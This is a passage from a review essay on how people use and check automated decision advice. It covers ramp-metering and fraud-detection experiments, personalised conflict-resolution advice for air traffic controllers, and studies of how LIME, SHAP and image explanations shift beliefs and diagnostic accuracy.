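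Giving reasons raised the median decision time from 5.98 to 9.5 seconds and did not improve accuracy. When the computer was reliable and answered first, median accuracy was 93.75 per cent with reasons and 100 per cent without them, a difference of one trial in 16. Some participants told Morar afterwards that they had treated the form as a separate task.

This is weak evidence against explanations, because the participants had to give reasons as well as read the computer's. Morar acknowledges that he cannot separate the two effects, and participants may have spent much of the extra time filling in the form. They also chose their reasons from a menu, so they could select a reason they had not thought of themselves. No menu would have included the hospital gates or the football match in the ring-road example. The rules also determined every answer, so an attentive participant could learn very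 little from the computer's reasons.

The sources conflict on whether it mattered who answered first. Morar and Baber (2017) state in the abstract of *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* that the order affected performance. Morar's thesis, completed the following year, contains a nearly identical summary in which the order did not affect performance. The thesis is the better guide because it also reports the statistical tests, which found no effect of order on accuracy, decision time or how often people gave the same answer as the computer. The abstract may be referring to Morar's finding that accuracy fell with reasons when the computer answered first.

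### Whether people followed the computer

Morar and Baber also conclude that people tended to accept the reliable computer's suggestions even when these were wrong, and relied on themselves when the computer was unreliable. They base this partly on how often participants and the computer gave the same answer, which was a median of 25 per cent of trials with the unreliable computer and 81.25 per cent with the reliable one. But a participant who ignored the computer and made no mistakes would have produced exactly these figures. Morar answers this objection, in connection with his third experiment, by saying that his participants did make mistakes. However, people who are right about nine times in ten will still produce figures close to these.

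An operator's accuracy can rise while her checking gets worse, because there are fewer faults to catch. Participants averaged 94 per cent accuracy with the reliable computer and 90 per cent with the unreliable one. But faults occurred in only 3 of 16 trials (18.75 per cent) with the reliable computer, compared with 75 per cent of trials with the unreliable one. If every mistake was a missed fault, participants missed about a third of the faults with the reliable computer and about 13 per cent with the unreliable one. These are upper limits, since Morar does not report how the mistakes were distributed.

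Morar's data cleaning is another reason for caution. For each participant, he removed trials that took more than one standard deviation longer than average, about one trial in eight or nine. Some of these may have been the trials that participants checked most carefully.

The participants' final choices are better evidence that they noticed how reliable the computer was. They chose their own answer over the computer's more often when the computer was unreliable, although nobody had told them which answers were correct. They were also slightly more likely to choose the computer's answer when it matched theirs. That choice made no difference to the decision, and Morar suggests that people may have preferred the computer to be accountable. Accountability would matter more in a control room, where somebody is responsible for the outcome, than it did to students working for course credit. A controller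 managing a real road might check the advice more carefully than the students did, but she might also check it less after months of good advice, which a one-hour experiment cannot show.

### Reading the errors as features, relevance and beliefs

Baber and colleagues use the second experiment to illustrate their process model, in which the ramp's number and location are features, the bubbles on the graph form a cluster, the definition of congestion is a belief, and pressing "submit" carries out a policy. People often missed differences in the ramp number, so they and the computer were attending to different features. They also often failed to recognise that the computer had misinterpreted the graph, especially when the ramp number was wrong too. Baber and colleagues treat this second error as a failure to align beliefs.

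They add that participants often treated the computer's answer as something to confirm, when it was meant to support their own decision. They consider this a particular problem when the computer is right a little over 80 per cent of the time, because people can ignore a computer that is usually wrong and follow one that is always right, but must pay close attention to every case when it is mostly right.

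This reading goes beyond the data, because neither ramp-metering experiment recorded what participants thought about the ramp numbers. A student who accepted advice about the wrong ramp may not have taken in the number, which would be a difference in features. She may have noticed it and thought it unimportant, which would be a difference in relevance. Or she may have assumed that the system would never confuse two ramps, which would be a fault in her mental model of the system. The eye-tracking results do not show which explanation is right, because a participant can look at a panel without reading it.

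The claim about beliefs is harder to support. All the participants had learned the same rules for reading the graph, so anyone who misread it had misapplied a rule they shared with the experimenters. The controller who knows that a football match has just ended has a reason to expect something other than what the system forecasts, but the ramp-metering task gave participants no knowledge of this kind. Students in the first experiment were also generally good at spotting suggestions that did not fit the graph.

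The rules were also fairly arbitrary. In Baber and colleagues' description of the task, a high rate should come down when many cars are waiting and stay the same when few are. The thesis's first experiment reverses this. The rules may have changed between experiments, or one description may be mistaken, but a student could follow either version without knowing anything about traffic. These experiments therefore provide evidence about whether people check that they and a system are using the same features, but almost none about what happens when two informed parties hold different beliefs.

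### Putting the information in one place

After the first experiment, Morar proposed moving related information closer together so that people would notice when it did not match. In the third experiment, 24 people with no experience of traffic management used two displays with the same information. The older display showed the ramp readings in a separate window below the map, and the user had to open the camera pictures. The newer one put the readings on the map beside each ramp and switched to the right camera when the user attended to an event.

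Under the new rules, congestion on the main road called for a low rate at the nearest ramp, and a queue overflowing on the ramp called for a high one. If the rate was already right, the correct response was to do nothing. Participants could consult the rules throughout. They did 60 trials in blocks of ten, and the computer's suggestion was correct in 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trials in a block.

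The newer display reduced the median time per trial from 14.3 to 10.05 seconds. Participants pressed the button that brought up the possible actions after 2.63 seconds instead of 7.12. They then took longer to choose an action, 7.04 seconds instead of 5.89, so they may have put off some of their checking until then. They rated the newer display as easier to use, with a median score of 77.5 out of 100, compared with 50 for the older one. Their ratings of mental workload did not differ reliably.

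Median accuracy was 90 per cent with the newer display and 95 per cent with the older one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the newer display, accuracy rose with the computer's reliability, from 85 per cent when the computer was least reliable to 95 per cent when it was most reliable. Morar found no reliable change with the older display, and suggests that people may go along with the computer more readily when the information is all in one place. If he is right, this should concern designers of explanations, because an explanation also gathers the relevant facts so that people don't have to look for them.

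But the change was one trial in a block of ten, and finding an effect with only one display does not show that the displays differ. The experiment also did not test Morar's proposed remedy, because the computer's suggestions were wrong only in the action they recommended, so the newer display had no mismatched ramps to reveal.

### Highlighting the evidence of fraud

Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, studied highlighting, the most common form of explanation. Thirty-six people tried to detect financial fraud, first unaided and then with a system that highlighted the important sources of information. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups, told three that the system was 100, 90 or 80 per cent reliable respectively, and did not tell the fourth how reliable it was.

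Only the people who believed the system was perfect consistently followed it. Their median accuracy rose to 100 per cent, while their decision time and the number of sources they looked at both fell by half. In the other three groups, the system made little difference to where people looked, and their decisions would have been more accurate if they had followed every suggestion. Starke and Baber conclude that these participants trusted their own judgement over the system's, although their own was significantly worse.

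Everyone worked unaided first, so practice could have made people faster in the second half. But all four groups had the same practice, and only one changed its behaviour so much. The groups averaged only nine people, which is a more serious weakness, particularly for comparing the groups told 80 and 90 per cent.

This result casts some doubt on the idea that an explainer can align two situation models by pointing to features. Highlighting a source did not by itself change what people attended to. Those who believed the system was infallible did begin to rely on the sources it highlighted, but they were deferring to it, and they looked at only half as many sources as before. If they had been wrong about its reliability, they would have been less likely to find out. The highlighting also gave no reasons, so the study cannot show whether people would have followed a 90 per cent reliable system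 more often if they had known why a source mattered.

In a related experiment on credit-card fraud, the computer named the pattern it had detected and displayed a dashboard of information relevant to that pattern. Morar, Baber and colleagues (2019), in *Drilling into dashboards*, found that people adapted their decisions to the computer's confidence. As in the other fraud experiment, people wanted to look for themselves, and they opened additional windows even when they did not need to. They still used their time efficiently and spent it on relevant information.

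### When to accept advice without checking

Checking for oneself takes time, and at some level of confidence it is no longer worth it. The Birmingham group has tried to calculate that level by using reinforcement learning to model how people use information when they make decisions. In *Why AI systems need to explain themselves*, Baber reports the result as the 94 per cent threshold for someone with no other source of information.

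For this line of work, Baber refers readers to Acharya, Howes and colleagues (2018), *Automation reliability and decision strategy*. They modelled how people search for information and make decisions when that information is more or less reliable. On their account, someone who doubts a recommendation should decide how best to use it rather than just ignore or reject it. They conclude that it makes sense to change strategy as reliability changes. For example, someone with a reliable system might check one source and accept the advice, while someone with an unreliable system might treat its output as one clue among several.

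Baber does not give the costs and benefits behind the 94 per cent figure, but any such threshold depends on them. A simple calculation, separate from the group's model, shows why. Let p be the probability that the advice is correct, G the benefit of accepting correct advice and L the loss from accepting wrong advice. If declining the advice costs nothing and gains nothing, accepting it is worthwhile when

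pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

If the benefit and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. A threshold of 94 per cent is right only if the loss is nearly 16 times the benefit. That threshold may be reasonable for closing a motorway but far too cautious for adjusting one set of lights by a few seconds, so an operator cannot use the same threshold for every job.

The condition that the person has no other source of information also matters, because participants in the ramp-metering task could compare the ramp numbers in a few seconds. A check that quick can be worth making even if the system is 97 per cent confident. Confidence also differs from reliability, because it is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right in the present case. An operator can use the 94 per cent threshold only if that estimate is accurate, meaning that the system is right about 94 per cent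 of the time when it is 94 per cent confident. A system using data from the wrong ramp might be very confident in every suggestion, including the wrong ones.

Participants in Starke and Baber's study followed a system described as 100 per cent reliable but not one described as 90 per cent reliable, as if they had a similar threshold. However, they had other sources of information, and on average they did worse by relying on them. If all mistakes were equally serious, they should have followed the 90 per cent reliable system unless they had a good reason to think it was wrong about a particular case. They could not identify such cases from an overall reliability figure, but they might have done so from an explanation that showed the data behind each suggestion, provided that they read it more carefully than most of Morar's students read the ramp numbers.

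## Simulator experiments: air traffic controllers and advice that matches their own methods

Air traffic controllers have more freedom than the participants in the ramp-metering experiments, who all followed the same few rules, so that each trial had one correct answer. A controller's basic task is to keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose two aircraft at the same level will reach their crossing point at about the same time. The controller can turn one to pass behind or in front of the other, slow it down or send it to another level. Any of these may be safe, and she may well have one she usually chooses. If a system recommends a different one, she may reject it for that reason alone, even if the advice is good.

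Several attempts to introduce software that resolves such conflicts have failed because controllers did not accept it. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn suspected that this was partly because the software's methods differed from the controllers' own. They call the match between the way an automated aid solves a problem and the way its operator would solve it "strategic conformance". An earlier European project had tried to build an aid around controllers' rules of thumb, but couldn't guarantee that its solutions would match those of any particular controller. Westin and his co-authors avoided this problem by recording controllers' solutions to conflicts and later replaying them to the same controllers as advice from a machine.

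### Replaying controllers' own solutions

They first did this in a European project called MUFASA. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) is an early report, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes the experiment in full. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part, including three trainees near the end of their training. Each simulated scenario lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict. All aircraft stayed at one level, so controllers could change only heading and speed. When a controller selected an aircraft, a ring around it, called a solution space diagram, showed which headings would lead to a conflict.

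In the first week, the controllers solved the conflicts unaided. In the fourth week, they met the same conflicts again, with advice that they had 15 seconds to accept or reject. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest was a colleague's solution that also worked but differed in the aircraft chosen, the kind of instruction or the direction of turn. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

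| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average agreement, in standard deviations from the mean | +0.23 | −0.23 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but traffic volume affected acceptance just as much. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure, which would mean that acceptance partly reflected how busy they were.

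The matching advice may also have been better advice. Suppose the better solution to a conflict is to turn one aircraft behind the other, and 12 of the 16 controllers do this while four turn it in front. Matching advice would then be the better solution for 12 controllers, and non-matching advice for only four. Controllers who recognised the better solution, whatever their own habit, would accept matching advice more often. Westin acknowledges that every planned conflict favoured some solutions over others, so the quality of the advice could account for part of the difference in acceptance.

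All of the advice was safe, and the researchers told the controllers beforehand that it would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. The experiment could therefore test whether controllers preferred their own kind of solution when another would also work, but not whether they would notice a bad one.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 solutions that were their own, the result that most interested the researchers. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) studied 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine in training, to find out why. The possible reasons were that controllers do not solve the same conflict the same way each time, that they distrust advice from a machine, or that the display had not shown them clearly enough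 why the advice made sense.

To check for inconsistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same conflict four times, with other scenarios in between. After choosing which aircraft to move, seven regularly sent it behind the other one, four regularly sent it in front, and three did each twice. Westin concludes in his thesis that controllers were consistent about broad choices like this one but not about details such as whether to turn left or right, or by how many degrees. A replay of a controller's exact turn could therefore differ from what that controller would do a few weeks later.

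An aid built from the controllers' stated preferences would have given some of them advice that did not match what they did. Seven people's solutions had regularly put one aircraft behind the other. Yet when the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve this conflict, nobody chose that arrangement, and four chose the reverse order.

To test the role of distrust, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more like what they would have done themselves, although the solutions were the same. How similar advice seems to a controller's own method may therefore depend partly on who the controller thinks gave it.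 Two participants agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one of them commented that there had been no reason to distrust it.

The nine trainees compared two versions of the solution space diagram. The simpler one showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed. The fuller one covered every available speed and drew each conflict zone as a triangle whose shape gave a clue to the other aircraft's position. Trainees said the fuller version made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand, but they accepted no more advice with it. Overall they accepted 14 of 18 pieces of matching advice (77.8 per cent) and 12 of 18 pieces of non-matching advice (66.7 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) also reports no significant effect of matching in nine trainees, but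 these appear to be the same nine people, so it adds little independent evidence.

With the fuller diagram, the trainees also used speed changes more often, presumably because they could now see which speeds were safe. The matching advice came from solutions they had found with the simpler diagram, so it may no longer have matched how they worked. A display meant to help operators understand advice can therefore change what they would have done without the advice.

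Inconsistency has the best support of the three explanations. The experiments on source and display were too small to rule out either of the others.

### Personal, group and optimal advice

A replay can only offer advice on a conflict that somebody has already solved. A later European project, MAHALO, used machine learning to generate advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the researchers analysed results from 32. The Italians averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedes more than 16, compared with two and a half years at Shannon.

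Each controller first solved six conflicts six times each, giving 36 solutions. Several weeks later they supervised a system that offered three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimal advice came from a program that had learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible. The researchers had hoped to train a separate network for each controller, but 36 solutions were too few, so they built the personal advice from patterns they found in each person's recordings.

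They also varied how much the display showed. The lowest level showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest also added a short text that explained the solution and gave the intended distance between the two aircraft.

Controllers did not consistently favour personal advice. On one of the two conflicts in Italy, they agreed most with the optimal advice. With the simplest display, they rated it as closer to their own preference than the personal advice. In Sweden, controllers preferred personal and group advice to optimal advice on one conflict, but agreed least with group advice on the other. The personal advice may have represented controllers' methods poorly, because it was based on only six solutions per conflict and most controllers had varied theirs. The optimal advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy, the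 program acted early and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart, whereas in Sweden it acted later and aimed for more than 10.

Controllers add their own margins to the legal minimum separation of 5 nautical miles, and these margins differ between controllers. The researchers split the controllers in each country into two groups by how close their usual margin was to the optimal advice. The closer group tended to respond more favourably. For example, on one Italian conflict with the fullest display, the median change to the recommended distance was zero in the closer group and 2.57 nautical miles in the other.

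The finding is plausible but needs confirming, because the researchers decided to divide the groups this way only after looking at the data. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and conflict allow 84 comparisons. Eleven were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about four, and one of the 11 was in the opposite direction.

Showing controllers more information had no overall effect on their responses, though the trend was slightly negative. Westin and colleagues suggest that once the display shows the intended distance, a controller can see that it isn't the one she would choose. In that case, the explanation succeeded in revealing a difference between her priorities and the system's, and acceptance fell as a result.

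Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into design guidelines. They concluded that controllers benefited most from highly personalised advice on a display that revealed little. They call this combination "confusing AI", because the system does the right thing and the user does not understand why. They add that transparency isn't required as long as the system does the right thing. But by "right" they mean similar to what the controller would do, and the display is one of the few ways she can find out whether the advice is right in any other sense. The conclusion also sounds firmer than the experiment's mixed results warrant.

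### Accepting advice and understanding it

For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imagined system that advises on conflicts. All eight would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven would then want no explanation. If they disagreed with the advice, only four would want one. Six wanted to know why the system had treated two apparently similar conflicts differently, and all eight wanted reasons they could put in a report.

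This is a sensible use of a busy controller's time, but she may never find out that she and the system reached the same answer for different reasons. Suppose she turns an aircraft left to keep it clear of a storm, and the system recommends the same turn because it shortens the route. If the storm moves across the shorter route the next day, the system will still recommend turning left, and she will have had no warning from their earlier agreement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of personal and moral advice, distinguishes agreement with an AI's decision from agreement with its reasoning. It cites earlier research in which people examined the reasoning less closely when they agreed with the conclusion.

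The replay experiments could not detect this problem. Strategic conformance is meant to cover both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but a replayed solution comes with no reasoning. In Baber's terms, the controller and the supposed machine agreed on an action, but their features and beliefs were left unstated. MUFASA shows that agreement on the action can be enough for acceptance, but it did not test whether explanations require agreement on features and beliefs.

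Fennedy and colleagues describe another air traffic control project, in which charts showed controllers which features had raised or lowered a predicted take-off delay. The project tried three methods of producing the charts, including LIME. Controllers criticised all three because the charts did not show why the features mattered to their work.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) come closest to observing disagreement about relevance as it happens. Controllers watched two programs manage a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display marked which other aircraft each program had treated as relevant to a decision. One program, Hawk, had treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw the same two aircraft and speeds, but pointed out that the gap was closing at only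 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". The display let them identify why Hawk was being too cautious. On another occasion, they could not work out why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation.

The second program, Falcon, planned for all the aircraft together and displayed complete plans, which the controllers found useful but harder to interpret. Procter and colleagues observed that controllers may still distrust a program whose behaviour is clear and safe if it falls short of their standards of good controlling. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers only observed, so the findings show how professionals judge a program's reasons but not whether judging those reasons improves decisions.

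Detailed reasons may also be more useful after a shift than during it. Two of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed said that comparing similar cases or learning from the system could wait until live work was over. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool suited to this later review. Controllers can replay each conflict a program detected and see which strategy the program chose and how it changed the aircraft's plans.

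### Advice that repeats the operator's mistakes

If an aid copies a controller's method, it will sometimes copy her errors, as Westin and colleagues conceded in 2015. It may also make her more confident in those errors, because people tend to treat agreement as confirmation. Suppose that a conflict has two possible solutions, one of them a mistake, and that the controller and an independent system each choose correctly 90 per cent of the time. They will both be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so when they agree they are right about 99 per cent of the time (81 ÷ 82). If the system simply copies her, they always agree and are still right only 90 per cent of the time. Its agreement is then no evidence that she is right, but she can't distinguish it on her screen from independent agreement.

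In his thesis, Westin warns that personalised systems can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. He and his co-authors had earlier proposed that a new aid could begin by closely matching the controller's own methods, then move gradually towards better solutions as trust grew. This might overcome the problem that controllers won't use a system until they trust it and can't learn to trust it until they use it. However, they would have developed that trust while the system was mostly showing them their own methods, so they would have little evidence about the quality of its own solutions when those began to appear.

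One compromise is to offer advice that falls between the controller's usual method and the most efficient solution. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews 16 papers, describes an experiment in which controllers liked advice that matched their own methods best, compromise advice nearly as much, and the most efficient advice least. In another study it reviews, a controller with very consistent habits accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to her own. A second controller, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it was more efficient. Results from two people only hint that experts may be the hardest to persuade to change a habit. The survey concludes that personalisation is important to acceptance, though much of its evidence comes from the experiments described above.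 It also notes that researchers on air traffic control have paid little attention to over-trust.

Cocchioni and colleagues likewise advise against systems that only imitate controllers. They recommend that a system look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where that is safe, and explain its reasons when it goes against those preferences. Controllers then get explanations when they are most likely to want them, but not when they and the system make the same mistake.

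### Advice based on a faulty sensor

Controllers in these experiments never had to catch advice that was wrong because of bad data. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this in 2017 with 16 students and staff who knew the solution space diagram well but were not professional controllers. The diagram used positions that aircraft broadcast about themselves, while the radar screen showed positions measured from the ground. In half of the test runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position. Its conflict zone was therefore in the wrong place on the diagram, and three of the four pieces of advice in the run were wrong.

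Participants could discover the fault by noticing that a conflict zone did not line up with the aircraft that caused it. The display made this easier for half of them, because clicking on a zone highlighted its aircraft and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its zone. This setup came much closer than Morar's third ramp-metering experiment to testing whether people notice a mismatch when related information is connected.

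In complicated traffic, participants with the linked display were more likely to identify the faulty aircraft and say what was wrong with its position, although the result only just reached statistical significance. In simpler traffic, the display did not reliably help. All participants had seen such failures in training and knew that position errors could occur, so people who did not expect a fault would probably have found fewer.

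Participants who identified the fault did not reliably reject the advice. Both groups often accepted wrong advice, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. One reason was that participants could steer an aircraft only after responding to the system's advice about it, and either button gave them control. Many pressed "accept" just to gain control and then steered the aircraft as they liked. Others thought the position error was sideways, which would make the advice inefficient but still safe, so they accepted it and made small corrections.

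The linked display did not save time either. In simple traffic with a fault, people who had it took longer to respond and inspected more aircraft. Most of them pointed at one aircraft after another to see which zone lit up. Only three used the quicker method of starting with the zones near the advice and tracing them back to the aircraft that produced them. Two of those three rejected nearly all the wrong advice, and only one other person in the experiment rejected as much of it.

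## Controlled experiments: explanations that fit or contradict what people believe

The air traffic experiments mostly varied the advice and recorded whether controllers accepted it. Other researchers have kept the advice the same and varied the explanation, and some have measured whether people understood the system or made better decisions.

### Measuring agreement

Endsley measures situation awareness by freezing a simulation at random moments and asking the operator what is going on. Human-factors researchers have proposed testing explanations of AI systems the same way, using her three levels. At the first level, perception, the user knows what the system has done or decided. At the second, comprehension, she knows why. At the third, projection, she can say what it will do next, or what it would do if circumstances changed. For example, researchers might ask an engineer monitoring a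 rover on another planet how much charge the battery holds, how much power the rover needs to reach its next stop, and whether it will have enough left for a scientific task there.

Such questions measure understanding and not agreement, since the ring-road controller could answer all of them and still disagree with the system's forecast.

Another test of understanding is to ask people to predict what the system will do. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, had 231 people predict the next moves of a simulated self-driving car before and after an explanation of its rules. Each person saw the same rules in one of four formats: a decision tree, one of two kinds of text, or a computer program. People rated the text as easier to use but predicted the car's behaviour better from the tree.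 Choosing between the two by satisfaction ratings, the easiest measure to collect, would therefore have meant choosing the less informative format.

Researchers who study teams compare what the members know. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, describes two common methods. In one, two teammates answer the same questions, and the researcher counts the matching answers. In the other, each teammate draws a map of the important concepts in their work, and the researcher counts the links that appear on both maps. In a study of 71 military combat teams, those whose members had more similar mental models tended to perform better. But similar models can contain the same mistakes, so many researchers also compare each person's answers with a correct standard.

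According to the review, researchers lack consistent terms and effective measures for models shared between people and AI systems. Many experiments on shared models never measure them. In one, researchers treated having a shared display as having a shared understanding of the task. Researchers can also measure only what they think to ask about, and their questions can change what people notice. For example, if they asked the controller about the football match, she would learn that it mattered.

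Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies, of which 39 concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision in principle. For example, a participant might see a defendant's record and an AI system's prediction and have to judge whether the defendant will reoffend, without being told how often such predictions are right or ever learning the outcome. If she follows a wrong prediction, her wrong decision is poor evidence that she relies on AI too much.

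### Reasons that people already believed

People seem to judge an AI system's reasons by comparing them with their own, so an explanation's effect may depend on what they already think. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested this in *Expl(AI)ned* by tracking how much weight people gave each feature before, during and after seeing explanations.

In the first experiment, 607 people recruited online decided whether to invest in a series of borrowers. Declining earned 10 units, while investing earned 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study, and participants saw ten characteristics of each, such as how agreeable, patient or competitive the person was. Participants made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with an AI system that predicted whether the borrower would repay, and then judged the first 10 borrowers again without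 help. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw a LIME chart of how much each characteristic had contributed.

At first, participants gave by far the most weight to agreeableness. According to the charts, agreeableness hardly affected the system's predictions, while competitiveness counted strongly against a borrower and patience in the borrower's favour. The charts changed participants' weights in the same directions, reducing the weight on agreeableness by 45 per cent and increasing the weight on patience by 95 per cent and on competitiveness by 240 per cent.

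Once participants no longer saw the charts, they still gave patience and competitiveness some of the extra weight, but their weighting of agreeableness returned to its original level. They had been warier of competitive borrowers from the start, investing in 56 per cent of the most competitive ones and 70 per cent of the others. They kept what they had learned only when it agreed with their earlier views.

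Their decisions got worse:

| Share of decisions that earned the most money | Alone | With the AI system | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Saw predictions and charts | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Most of the harm occurred in decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that one of them would repay, people who had seen the charts overruled it 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent in the other group. They made the right decision in 53.5 per cent of these cases, compared with 78.9 per cent in the other group. The prediction already accounted for the borrower's competitiveness, so anyone who marked the borrower down for it was in effect counting it twice.

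This result fits poorly with the theory that an explanation works by aligning features and relevance. Participants had learned which features mattered to the system, and in which direction, so on one measure their understanding had improved. But they accepted its predictions less often and made worse decisions. Their expectations of the system's accuracy were about the same as the other group's, so a loss of confidence in it doesn't explain the difference. They seem not to have known how much one feature should count once the system had weighed all ten.

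In the second experiment, 153 people who worked in the German property industry estimated the price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The experts used sliders to state how many euros each characteristic added or took away, and how confident they were. They then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI system's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values. SHAP, like LIME, divides a prediction among the features, here in euros. Finally, they set the sliders again.

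People who saw no explanation changed their estimates of what each characteristic was worth by about €166 on average, with or without predictions. Those who saw explanations changed them by €299. Bauer and colleagues described each expert's later belief as a weighted average:

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

Here a is the weight an expert keeps on the earlier belief, so an expert with a = 1 ignores the explanation and one with a = 0 adopts it completely. Seeing explanations shifted about 25 percentage points of weight from the earlier belief to the explanation.

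The shift in experts' beliefs depended on whether the explanation agreed with them about the direction of an effect, such as whether a balcony raises or lowers the price. When experts were confident in a belief, each extra €100 in the explanation moved their later belief by about €45 if the directions agreed and about €15 if they didn't. When they were less confident, the difference was too small to be reliable.

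Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with her. That is true if she knows how good the explanation is. If she doesn't, an explanation that contradicts her belief, such as a claim that balconies make flats cheaper, gives her reason to doubt both the explanation and the belief, and the surer she is of her belief, the more she should doubt the explanation. This defence is weaker for the first experiment, because the researchers chose characteristics that people were unlikely to have strong views about and told participants how well the system performed.

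The experts also applied what they had learned from the explanations to a city where it might not hold. Their last task was to price a flat, without any help, in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany that the system had never covered and that has a very different housing market. The explanations had linked Green voters to higher prices in Frankfurt and Cologne. For Chemnitz, experts who had seen the explanations gave an average of €3,140 in a district with few Green voters and €6,092 in one with many, while those who had seen only predictions gave €5,141 and €4,600. The difference between the two groups was only weakly significant for districts with many Green voters, and the explanations did not reliably make the Chemnitz estimates more or less accurate.

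Bauer and colleagues randomly assigned whether people saw explanations, but not whether the explanations fitted their beliefs. Fit depended on what each person already thought, and the beliefs that the system confirmed may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being right more often. The experiments are therefore good evidence that explanations change beliefs, and somewhat weaker evidence that fit makes the change last.

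### When the advice is biased

Researchers at the University of Michigan ran a randomised trial with deliberately biased AI models. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray that the model's output was based on.

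Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how far the models moved that figure.

| Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models treated signs of old age as signs of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density in patients over 80 as an example of the irrelevant information. Michigan Engineering describes a patient without pneumonia whom some clinicians diagnosed with it, even though the model's explanation clearly marked irrelevant features outside the lungs.

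With the biased models, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that explanations recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but it gives no good reason to think they did.

The trial measured clinicians' decisions, not how they interpreted the pictures. Some may not have noticed that the marks were in the wrong place. Others may have noticed but thought of an innocent reason, like the imagined radiologist who supposed that a patient had coughed during the scan. Others may have realised that the model was using the wrong information but let its diagnosis influence them anyway. Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A picture that marks a bone leaves the viewer to work out that the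 model has mistaken age for disease. A plain sentence saying so might have been harder to miss, but the trial did not include one.

More recent evidence on medical images is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies, 15.7 per cent of its total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI system's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. This fits the Michigan result, since the prediction changed clinicians' decisions and the map added little.

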